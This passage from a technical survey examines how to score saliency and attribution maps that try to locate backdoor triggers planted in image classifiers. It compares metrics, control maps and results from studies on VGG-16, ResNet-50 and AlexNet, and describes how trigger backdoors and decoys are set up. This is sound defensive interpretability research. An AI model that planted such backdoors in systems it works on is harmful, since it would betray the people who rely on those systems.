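A lower error is better. The small box misses 1,200 trigger pixels, for an error of 1,200/50,176, or 0.024. The large box covers the whole trigger but adds 2,000 other pixels, for an error of 0.040. The blank map misses all 1,600 trigger pixels, yet its error of 0.032 is lower than the large box's. The hazy map has the highest error, 0.097, even though it separates the trigger perfectly from its surroundings. When a trigger covers 3% of the image, a map can score well on this measure while containing almost nothing.

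Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of their paper on red teaming, used this score, and most of the 16 methods they tested lost to a blank map. They commented that a map can still be informative without filling the trigger's exact outline. But they also noted that a blank map is not hard to beat, because highlighting one trigger pixel and nothing else is enough. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that the comparison says little about how useful the maps are. In a later version of the paper they replaced L1 error with the correlation between map and mask:

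$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar M$ are averages over the image. Correlation does not change when every value in the map is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. It is therefore 1 for the hazy map, and it is undefined for the blank map, which has no variation to correlate.

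The table gives all the scores. A pixel counts as marked if its value is above half the map's maximum. Where pixels are tied, the entries are averages over random choices.

| Score | Large box | Small box | Hazy map | Blank map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Top-*k* precision | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Pointing game, no margin | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
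| Distance between centres (lower is better) | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 | undefined |
| Relevance mass | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.25 | undefined |
| L1 error (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.097 | 0.032 |
| Correlation | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.00 | undefined |

The large box scores better than the small one on IoU, recall, top-$k$ precision and correlation, and worse on the pointing game, relevance mass and L1 error. The two boxes tie on the distance between centres. The hazy map is the best or joint best on six scores and the worst on relevance mass and L1 error.

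Real maps show similar reversals. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tested two versions of its method on the same type of network. The contrastive version subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it. It scored higher than the plain version in the pointing game on one set of photographs (85.1% against 79.3%), but had a higher error rate when drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs (57.0% against 38.7%). This is probably because subtraction leaves only the most distinctive parts of an object, which are enough for pointing to it but not for outlining it.

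Scores that don't use a mask disagree too. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 of them, including deletion tests and measures of how stable or how concentrated a map is. It found no significant correlation between scores of different types. Even among the scores meant to measure faithfulness, no pair was significantly correlated for every network and dataset.

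Different scores sometimes agree, though. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares 15 methods. A version of integrated gradients that averages over random noise images as references came first on seven of nine scores and second on the other two. This result is much more convincing than a win on one score.

### Restoring the marked pixels

All the scores so far treat every trigger pixel as equally correct. If the network responds to only part of the trigger, a map that correctly marks only that part scores lower on IoU, recall and top-$k$ precision. The pointing game and relevance mass give that map a full score, but they would give the same score to a map that marks only a part the network ignores. The alternative is to use the map to choose the pixels in the restoring test described earlier for trigger fragments. The experimenter replaces the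 marked pixels of the stamped image $x'$ with the corresponding pixels of the clean image $x$ and checks the network's prediction for the result, $\hat x$.

Replacing the marked pixels with those from the clean photograph avoids the unnatural images of an ordinary deletion test because $x$ and $x'$ are identical outside the trigger. Any marked pixels outside the trigger therefore stay the same. If the map marks the whole trigger, the result is exactly the clean photograph, however ragged the marked region is.

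The only images unfamiliar to the network are those with a partly restored trigger. Lin and colleagues say the procedure avoids the problem of unnatural images, while Yang and colleagues concede that it can't remove the problem completely. They argue that the remaining effect is small because a trigger changes the image so little. This argument is more convincing for a faint trigger than for an opaque square of 1,600 pixels.

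Lin and colleagues measure two things after restoring. The recovering rate is the share of the $n$ test images that the network now assigns to their true class $y$:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{\#\{x : f(\hat x)=y\}}{n}$$

The recovering difference counts how many pixels still differ from the clean image:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{\|x-\hat x\|_0}{\|x\|_0}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. Restoring the large box removes the whole trigger, so the recovering difference is 0 and the network sees the original photograph. Restoring the small box leaves 1,200 trigger pixels, for a recovering difference of 0.024 if the photograph has no pure black pixels. Whether the label recovers depends on whether the remaining L-shaped piece still activates the backdoor.

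A map that marked the entire image would score perfectly on both measures, so they should be used with IoU or a limit on the marked area. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, for example, Grad-CAM had a recovering rate of 1.00 but an IoU of only 0.16.

The recovering difference also grows with the size of the trigger. A map that misses three-quarters of a 20 × 20 trigger scores 0.006, while one that misses three-quarters of a 60 × 60 trigger scores 0.054. Lin and colleagues found higher values for larger triggers and concluded that the methods perform poorly on them, but some of that increase follows from the formula. Dividing by the number of trigger pixels instead would make scores comparable across trigger sizes.

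Yang and colleagues restore a fixed share of the pixels, taking the highest-ranked ones first, so marking every pixel doesn't improve a map's score. They then recompute the attack success rate with the restored image $\hat x$ in place of the stamped one. A lower remaining attack success rate is better. This rate and the recovering rate can sum to less than one, because a restored image can end up in a third class. Suppose 70 of 100 images return to their true class, 20 stay in the target class and 10 go elsewhere. The recovering rate is then 0.70 and the remaining attack success rate is 0.20. The recovering rate also can't exceed the network's accuracy on the clean images unless partly restored images are easier to classify.

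Both rates change only when the predicted class does. The fractional logit change is more sensitive. One part of it, $\Delta_t$, puts the target-class logit on the same scale as in the test of trigger fragments, from 1 for the fully stamped image to 0 for the clean one. The other part follows the logit $f_y$ of the true class and rises from 0 to 1 as that class recovers:

$$\Delta_y = \frac{f_y(\hat x)-f_y(x')}{f_y(x)-f_y(x')}$$

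Yang and colleagues combine the two into one score and average it over the images:

$$\text{FLC} = \Delta_y^2 + (1-\Delta_t)^2$$

The score is 0 if restoring the pixels the map picked had no effect and 2 if it completely undid the trigger. The score includes the true class because restoring those pixels could confuse the network, lowering the target's logit without bringing back the right answer.

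Suppose the trigger raises the target logit from 2 to 12 and lowers the true class's logit from 9 to 3, and restoring the small box changes them to 11 and 4.5. Then $\Delta_t$ is 0.9, $\Delta_y$ is 0.25, and the score is 0.0625 + 0.01, or about 0.07. The network still predicts the target class, so this image counts as a complete failure for both rates, even though the logits show that the small box contained something the network used.

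Squaring removes the sign of $\Delta_y$. If the true class's logit had fallen to 1.5 instead of rising to 4.5, $\Delta_y$ would be −0.25, but the score would be the same. Reporting the two fractions separately avoids this problem.

### How scoring goes wrong

Drawing one box around everything a map highlights makes the score depend on the outermost highlighted pixels. Suppose a map marks the trigger perfectly but also marks a speck of 5 × 5 pixels in the opposite corner of the image. Its pixel-by-pixel IoU is 0.98, but a box around all the marked pixels covers the whole image and lowers the IoU to 0.03. A box can also inflate the score, since a map that marked only the trigger's four corner pixels would score perfectly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their single box can't handle several triggers at once. Keeping only the largest connected region, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for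 Grad-CAM, removes stray specks but would also discard all but one of several lesions. Planted features rarely need a box, because their exact masks are available.

Thresholds cause more trouble because they can change a map's score. Consider a map that is 1 on the small box, 0.5 on the rest of the trigger, 0.18 on the rest of the large box, and 0 elsewhere. Its IoU is 0.25 with a threshold of 0.6, 1.00 with a threshold of 0.2, and 0.44 with a threshold of 0.15. Researchers have used both 0.2 and 0.15. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found such differences in method throughout the literature on locating objects. Some researchers divided the map by its maximum, while others also shifted its minimum to zero. That shift alone would turn the hazy map into a perfect copy of the mask, raising its relevance mass from 0.25 to 1 and cutting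 its L1 error from 0.097 to 0. In one paper, researchers chose the threshold by looking at a few pictures, and in others they chose their settings on the test images.

Reported accuracy on bird photographs had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. But when Choe and colleagues gave every method the same number of labelled images for tuning and the best threshold for its maps, the five newer methods did not improve much on the original one. The researchers recommend scores that don't depend on a single threshold. For exact masks, they compute precision and recall at every threshold and take the area under the curve, which is 1 for the hazy map.

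Tuning a threshold separately for each method can be fair, because gradient maps are sparse and Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so a threshold that suits one may work badly for the other. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tuned the threshold on separate images, and the best values ranged from 0 to 5 times the map's average. But tuning requires images with known answers, which a person examining an ordinary network doesn't have, so the scores describe each method at its best.

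The same problem arises whenever a study tries several settings and reports the best one. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one map and reported the highest result for each method and score. Grad-CAM has only one channel, so it didn't benefit from this choice, although the study tried three layers for it. The study also left out images for which Grad-CAM returned an all-zero map. Users would see those maps as failures, so omitting them makes Grad-CAM look better than it is.

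In the extreme case, a saliency method is trained using the same score that is used to test it. Kavak and Wachinger describe one such method, DiffIG, which uses a model trained to predict its own insertion and deletion score. A good score is then weak evidence that the maps are right, and a mask not used in training would be a better test.

Signed maps need particular care because many methods give negative values to pixels that lower the output, while the mask contains only zeros and ones. A map that is +1 on the left half of the trigger, −1 on the right half, and 0 everywhere else marks the trigger exactly. But each pixel on the right half differs from the mask by 2, so the L1 error is 1,600/50,176, or 0.032, the same as for the blank map. The correlation with the mask is 0, and relevance mass is undefined because the positive and negative values cancel. A map with a total of +100 on the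 trigger and −50 elsewhere would have a relevance mass of 2, even though a share can't exceed 1.

Taking absolute values makes every score for the half-positive map perfect. Keeping only the positive values also gives a perfect relevance mass, but top-$k$ precision falls to just over one half because the map then ranks the right half of the trigger no higher than the background. Oliveira and colleagues take absolute values, whereas Murphy and Shrestha keep the positive part when they compute relevance mass.

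Whether to score absolute or signed values depends on what the mask means. Absolute values are appropriate if it marks where the network finds any relevant information. If it marks what supports the target class, a negative value on a backdoor trigger may be a real mistake. However, the trigger as a whole supports the target class, but individual pixels in it need not. A plain gradient can also be negative at a pixel that supports the class, because it measures the effect of making that pixel brighter. The choice can change how methods rank, so a study should make it before looking at the results.

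### Which score to use

The pointing game or the distance between centres is enough when the map only has to locate the region. An engineer checking whether a network is reacting to a sticker on a road sign only needs the map to show where the sticker is, and a small box does this as well as a perfect outline. The pointing game is better suited to noisy maps with one clear peak, while the distance between centres is less affected by a single extreme pixel.

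Outlining the whole feature matters when someone will use the map to remove a trigger or measure a lesion. Top-$k$ precision is a good default because it needs no threshold and every method marks the same number of pixels. IoU is more informative when a method produces a definite region and the region's size is part of the result. Relevance mass is useful when the map's values are supposed to add up to the network's output, and correlation is useful when only their relative sizes matter. L1 error is hard to recommend for small triggers.

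Of the approaches here, only restoring the marked pixels to their clean values tests whether the network uses the part of the trigger that the map marks. If the small box in the example contains everything the backdoor needs, restoring it brings back every label that the network would get right on the clean image, even though the box's IoU is 0.25. A good map can still fail this test if either half of the trigger is sufficient by itself, because the label won't recover while one half remains.

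Plotting the remaining attack success rate against the number of restored pixels shows more than any single cut-off. If the rate drops to zero after 400 pixels, the map has identified a small part of the trigger on which the backdoor depends. If it drops only at 1,600, either the map ranked the important pixels low or the network responds to any fragment of the trigger. Restoring the same number of random trigger pixels helps to distinguish these explanations, because a good map should lower the rate sooner than random choice does.

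## Baselines and controls a score must beat

Evaluators need to compare each score with those of control maps that contain no information about the backdoor. For a trigger of 3 × 3 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, a top-*k* precision of 0.58 is far above the 0.009 expected from picking pixels at random, but a simple edge detector can also reach 0.58 without using the network. Controls that don't use the network take the least computation, so it makes sense to run them first.

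### Maps made without the network

A random map gives each pixel an independent random value. In a 224 × 224 image with a 40 × 40 pixel trigger, its expected top-*k* precision, pointing-game score and relevance mass are all about 3.2%, the trigger's share of the image. A method that scores clearly higher places its attribution on the trigger more than chance would.

A random map with independent pixels is a poor baseline for methods that produce smooth maps, however. Its top 1,600 pixels almost always include about 50 trigger pixels, whereas a randomly placed 40 × 40 square misses a trigger in the corner about 95% of the time. A smooth map can therefore score well or badly by luck when there are few test images. The evaluator can blur the random map until it is as smooth as the real ones. If the trigger moves between images, it is better to score each real map against the mask of a different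 image, because this also preserves any tendency of the method to highlight the centre.

A blank (all-zero) map shows whether a score rewards marking nothing, as L1 error does when triggers are small. Casper and colleagues included a blank map and an edge detector in their comparison. Relevance mass and correlation are undefined for a blank map, so evaluators should decide in advance to count such maps as failures rather than drop them.

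A centre-weighted map, a bright spot that fades towards the edges, shows how much of a score comes from position alone. This matters most for photographs, whose subjects tend to be in the middle. Even a randomly placed trigger covers central pixels slightly more often, because it has to fit inside the image. In the 40 × 40 example, the trigger covers the central pixel 4.7% of the time, against 3.2% for an average pixel. For a trigger that is always in the same corner, the right control is a bright spot in that corner, which would score perfectly.

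An edge detector tests whether the trigger's appearance explains the score. The Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, so it returns zero wherever the image is flat. Around a white 3 × 3 square on plain grey, the response is strongest at the square's four corners. It is half as strong at the square's other four border pixels and at the 12 pixels that touch the square from outside. The top nine pixels are the four corners and five of those 16 tied pixels, which gives an average of 5.25 hits, or a top-*k* precision of 0.58. The filter also wins the pointing game every time. On a plain 40 × 40 square, its top-*k* precision is only about 0.12 because it misses the interior, so how hard this control is to beat depends on the trigger.

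These controls can expose a bad score as well as a bad method. Stassin and colleagues ranked a random map, an edge detector and a centred spot alongside nine real methods. No faithfulness score consistently put all three near the bottom. With ResNet-50, two kinds of deletion test ranked the random map well, and another score ranked the centred spot best on one dataset and worst on another.

### Networks that have not learned the trigger

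The next control is to apply the same attribution method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produce nearly the same map after the weights are randomised, even though the network's decisions change completely. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why this happens with guided backpropagation and some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

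In an untrained network, guided backpropagation can highlight a white trigger simply because the trigger is white. The units' weight vectors point in all directions, and ReLU switches off the units whose vectors point away from the image. The plain gradient adds the remaining vectors with positive and negative signs, so they largely cancel. Guided backpropagation keeps only those with positive signs, and their sum points roughly towards the image. Zheng and colleagues prove that with one random hidden layer and enough units, the map is approximately a rescaled copy of the image. In experiments with VGG-16, maps also resembled the image more closely when the weights were random than when they were trained.

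The evaluator should compare the localisation scores of maps from the trained and untrained networks. If the trained network's maps score no higher, training on the trigger has contributed nothing measurable to the score. Checking only whether the map changes when the weights do isn't enough, because Stassin and colleagues found that a random map does well on that kind of test, since it is different every time.

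A trained network's saliency map may highlight anything conspicuous, whether or not the network has learned a backdoor. The most informative control is therefore a clean network, trained on the same photographs without the trigger and then shown the same stamped images. The evaluator computes maps for the target class in both the clean and backdoored networks. If the trigger stands out equally in both maps, the method does not reveal the backdoor, and someone inspecting the clean network could wrongly conclude that it has one.

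The clean network's score need not be zero, because a white square can affect its output too. The evaluator should measure how much stamping the square on an image changes the target logit in each network. Suppose the logit rises by 10 in the backdoored network and by 0.2 in the clean one. Integrated gradients produces values that add up to the change in output, so the total attribution on the trigger should be far smaller in the clean network. Dividing by the map's total or maximum can hide this difference, so it helps to compare the raw values too.

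### How methods fared in XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) compares 16 attribution methods with four controls: a random map, two edge detectors (Sobel and Laplace), and the image itself used as a map. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, containing T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. The benchmark has one linear task and three non-linear ones.

| Task | What determines the label |
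|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | the same, but the shape is multiplied into the background instead of added |
| XOR | both shapes are present, with either the same sign or opposite signs |
| Moving shapes | a T or an L at a random position and rotation |

The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or greyscale ImageNet photographs. The study used a fully connected network and a small convolutional network for all four tasks, and also logistic regression for the linear task. It required about 80% accuracy and scored only images that every suitable classifier got right.

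Popular methods often did not do significantly better than the random map or the edge detectors. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every method on the XOR and moving-shape tasks. No method was best throughout. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different maps. On moving shapes over smoothed noise, the convolutional network's maps scored higher than the fully connected network's, although the networks were 100% and 99.5% accurate, respectively.

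The edge detectors had an advantage on moving shapes. To make that task learnable, the researchers gave the shape a weight of 38% to 60% in the mixture of shape and background, compared with 2% to 10% in the linear task. They acknowledge that the shapes were more conspicuous than most objects of interest in real images.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced PatternLocal in 2025. On moving shapes over smoothed noise, PatternLocal did much better than other attribution methods, but it too only matched the edge detectors or did worse. The edge detectors failed on artificial brain lesions, which lack clear edges. Losing to an edge detector is therefore partly a sign that the planted feature was too easy to find without the network.

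### Pixels that only cancel noise

Most methods scored worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. The researchers attribute this to suppressor variables, such as the tissue pixels that help a network isolate a lesion. When neighbouring pixels share noise, the network can estimate the noise under a shape from the pixels beside the shape.

Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Let the label $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\eta$ be random noise:

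$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

If $z=-1$ and $\eta=3$, the pixels are 2 and 3, and the score is correctly −1. A classifier that used only the second pixel would be guessing. Yet the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so a map of absolute gradients rates them equally. A deletion test also marks the second pixel as important, because setting it to zero changes the score from −1 to 2, which is the wrong class.

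Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive this result for a more general case and many attribution methods. If the noise in the informative pixel has standard deviation $s_1$, the noise in the suppressor has standard deviation $s_2$, and their correlation is $c$, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor a weight $c\,s_1/s_2$ times as large as the informative pixel's, with the opposite sign. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the informative pixel, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times as large, even though the suppressor contains no information about the label.

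Researchers disagree about whether such a pixel deserves attribution. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has the latter. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues defend the same requirement on practical grounds in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). A radiologist who sees healthy tissue highlighted might reject a good model that was only using the tissue to correct for background brightness. Haufe and colleagues favour methods such as Pattern, which scores each pixel by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the scores are 1 and 0.

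The opposing view is that a map should describe the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that how Shapley values should treat correlated features depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, attributions that followed the model were better at identifying which changes would lower an applicant's predicted risk. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, attributions that followed correlations in the data identified more of those genes. Chen and colleagues nevertheless think it is best to be true to the model in most applications. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses, for example to remove unused ones.

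Much of the disagreement is about what "using" a pixel means. Editing only the second pixel changes the output. In the real world, a change in the shared noise would change both pixels together, and the output would stay the same. A faithfulness test is about the first kind of change, so it counts the second pixel as used.

How strictly to score a map around a trigger depends on whether the trigger is opaque or translucent. An opaque trigger erases the photograph beneath it, leaving no background to subtract. A translucent trigger leaves some of the photograph visible, and the network may use the surrounding pixels to cancel it, so a halo of saliency around the trigger could be faithful. The evaluator can check by altering a ring of pixels around the trigger and seeing whether the target logit changes.

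### Conspicuous or informative?

In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps respond to what a network has learned about a feature or to how conspicuous the feature is. They added a translucent white watermark, consisting of a logo and text, to photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark covered 1,983 pixels, or 12% of the 128 × 128 image. They prepared the same 9,600 photographs in three ways:

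- Informative: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- Balanced: half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- Absent: no training image had it.

Convolutional networks with three convolutional layers were trained on each version of the data, using five random splits and five sets of initial weights. Performance was measured as the probability that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. Networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 when the watermark still predicted the label but only 0.79 when it no longer did, which shows that they relied on it. Networks trained with the balanced watermark scored about 0.89 either way.

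All networks then received the same test photographs with and without the watermark. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution per watermark pixel by the average per pixel of the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that watermark pixels received the same attribution as the average pixel in the image. The table shows the results for watermarked cats; those for dogs were slightly lower. Deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients that uses random sampling, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ use different rules for passing the score back.

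| Method | Informative in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The networks that had never seen the watermark in training highlighted it most. On cat photographs without the watermark, the same pixels scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Across all three kinds of network, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the score, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. Moving the watermark to random positions gave similar results.

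For some methods, brightness explains much of this. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark less attribution than the same pixels got without it. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with the watermark. These methods in effect multiply a gradient by the pixel value, and the white watermark now had values near zero, so one would expect its attribution to fall. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to its edges than to its brightness.

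The watermark experiment probably understates what learning could contribute in a backdoor test, because an 80/20 watermark is a much weaker cue than a trigger that switches nearly every prediction. Some of the attribution in the clean networks may also be correct, since their performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photographs had a watermark. The study did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion.

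But a weak cue isn't the full explanation. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and made overall lightness informative by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle ones. The networks relied heavily on lightness, scoring 0.97 on data with the same lightness pattern but 0.64 on balanced data. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of attribution on the lightness channel mainly followed the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the network had learned.

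A bright trigger can inflate every method's score in a comparison. It can also distort the ranking, since methods that respond strongly to brightness or edges gain the most. Clark and colleagues raise the same concern about artificial lesions that stand out from the surrounding tissue, and call for planted features that blend into the image.

### Designing a fairer trigger

One way to make a trigger blend in is to match its brightness and contrast to the surrounding pixels. If those pixels have mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the experimenter replaces the pattern $\Delta$ with

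$$\Delta' = \mu_s + \sigma_s\,\frac{\Delta-\mu_\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

where $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the pattern's own mean and standard deviation. The network then has to recognise the arrangement of light and dark, so the pattern needs some texture; a plain square has no contrast to rescale. On a clear sky $\sigma_s$ is almost zero and the trigger would disappear, so the experimenter should set a minimum contrast or avoid such places. The attack success rate must remain high, while the edge detector and the image itself should score close to chance.

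Moving the trigger removes the advantage of a fixed position but does not make the trigger less conspicuous, as the results with moving watermarks show.

A decoy patch controls for the trigger's conspicuousness. It matches the trigger in size, brightness and contrast but carries no information about the label. For instance, the trigger could have left-sloping stripes and the decoy right-sloping ones. During training, the experimenter adds the decoy equally often to every class, in images with and without the trigger, and never changes a label because of it. Adding the decoy to a test image should then barely change the logits. When both patches appear in the same image, a useful map gives the trigger more attribution than the decoy, whereas an edge detector should give both about the same score.

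The two patches may still differ in ways the experimenter overlooked. Training another set of networks with the roles reversed controls for this. Suppose pattern A gets 0.20 more attribution than pattern B when A is the trigger, but B gets 0.10 less than A when B is the trigger. The average advantage of being the trigger is (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = 0.05, and the other 0.15 comes from A's appearance. Yang and Kim's model contrast similarly compares networks given the same image but trained on different tasks.

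### Reporting the difference

Testing more images can't replace training more networks, because all the maps from one network share its quirks. With 1,440 test images per split, Clark and colleagues obtained *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁶ even for the difference that explained only 2% to 3% of the variance. The size of a difference and how much it varies between networks are more informative than such a *p*-value.

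A good design pairs each backdoored network with a clean one that starts from the same weights and trains on the same photographs. For every stamped image, the evaluator subtracts the clean network's score from the backdoored network's, then averages these differences to get one number per pair. Subtracting within images removes much of the variation that arises because some photographs are harder than others. With $m$ pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is

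$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the $m$ numbers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. If five pairs give differences of 0.10, 0.14, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, the mean is 0.10, $s$ is 0.032, $t$ is 2.78, and the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.14.

The same calculation works for comparing a method with an edge detector, or two methods with each other, as long as both are scored on the same images and networks. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is less sensitive because it ignores this pairing. A study that makes many such comparisons should also correct for some looking significant by chance, as Stassin and colleagues did with the Holm–Bonferroni method.

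## How attribution methods compare on backdoored convolutional networks

Three studies have compared attribution methods on backdoored networks, and they disagree on which is best. Occlusion, for example, beat 15 other methods in one study, but in another it was the worst of seven at finding large triggers in random positions on ResNet-50. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the scores and settings the studies used.

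### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin and colleagues open with an example in which they stamped a yellow square in the corner of a photograph of a harvester in a hayfield. A backdoored network labelled the picture "tench", a fish, but the saliency map highlighted the hay rather than the square.

To find out how common such failures are, Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks trained on ImageNet. Eighteen networks had a single trigger, a grey square in one of three sizes, placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture and led to eight target classes. The researchers drew 100 test photographs, kept those that a network classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, and ran seven attribution methods on them at default settings. They then drew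 one box around whatever each map highlighted and measured its overlap with the trigger as intersection over union (IoU). They also restored the clean pixels inside the box and counted how often the network then predicted the true label (the recovering rate).

The table averages their results over the networks in each group.

| Method | IoU, one trigger, corner | IoU, one trigger, random position | IoU, eight triggers | Recovering rate, one trigger | Recovering rate, eight triggers |
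|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Each of the seven methods had the highest IoU on at least one of the 18 single-trigger networks. The architecture made a large difference. The input gradient had the highest IoU on four of the six AlexNets but on none of the six VGG-16s, and its average IoU was 0.59 on the AlexNets and 0.43 on the VGG-16s.

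LIME had the best recovering rate in both groups. With eight triggers, it came first on 14 of 18 networks, including five ties with occlusion, and its rate was at least 0.96 on 16 of the 18. Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME is the only one of the seven methods that can uncover the entire trigger. The IoU figures don't support a claim that strong, since LIME ranked sixth of seven by IoU on the eight-trigger networks. Its boxes usually contained what the network needed, but they did not fit the trigger well.

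### Good recovery with poor overlap

Grad-CAM shows how a method can score very differently on the two measures. On the ResNet-50 with a 20 × 20 trigger in the corner, its IoU was 0.16 and its recovering rate was 1.00. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels. Even a box exactly around the cell that holds the trigger would have an IoU of only 400/1,024, or 0.39. Enlarging the map to the size of the image also spreads the bright cell into its neighbours. A box of 50 × 50 pixels around the trigger would have an IoU of 400/2,500, or 0.16, which matches the observed value. Restoring every pixel in that box recovers the clean photograph, so the network predicts the true label again.

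A 60 × 60 trigger in the corner nearly fills a 64 × 64-pixel block of four cells. With that trigger, Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.74, the highest of any method on that network.

A low IoU can also mean that a method highlighted too little of the trigger. With a 40 × 40 corner trigger on VGG-16, Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.17, almost the same as in the first example, but its recovering rate was only 0.13. VGG-16 has a finer grid, and Lin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, leaving enough of the trigger to keep the backdoor active.

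Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, so it misses the trigger when Grad-CAM does. On the AlexNet with a 20 × 20 trigger at random positions, guided backpropagation had an IoU of 0.53, but Grad-CAM missed the trigger almost completely (0.02), and Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.08.

LIME's errors look more like Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50. When the eight triggers differed in shape, LIME's IoU was between 0.13 and 0.18, yet its recovering rate was 0.97 or higher on four of the six networks. If its boxes contained the whole trigger, an IoU of 0.17 means that they had about six times its area. Lin and colleagues give the trigger's size as 60 × 60 pixels in one place and 20 × 20 in another. A box with six times the trigger's area would cover about 5% of the image for the smaller size but over 40% for the larger, and someone looking for the cause of an error would learn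 little from a box that big.

### Trigger size and position

The effect of trigger size on how easily the input gradient found the trigger depended on the network and on where the trigger was.

| Network and trigger position | 20 × 20 | 40 × 40 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, corner | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, random | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-50, corner | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
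| AlexNet, corner | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| AlexNet, random | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

*IoU of input-gradient maps with a single trigger.*

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline on VGG-16 to the maps marking only the edges of a large trigger, whereas on ResNet-50 and AlexNet they covered it. This can't be the full explanation, because a box around the complete outline of a square also contains the inside, so the maps must have missed part of the outline too. The drop in recovering rate from 0.73 to 0.24 over the same three triggers supports this. When the trigger moved around, larger sizes hardly affected the results on VGG-16 (0.92, 0.89 and 0.84), so neither the architecture nor trigger size alone explains the decline.

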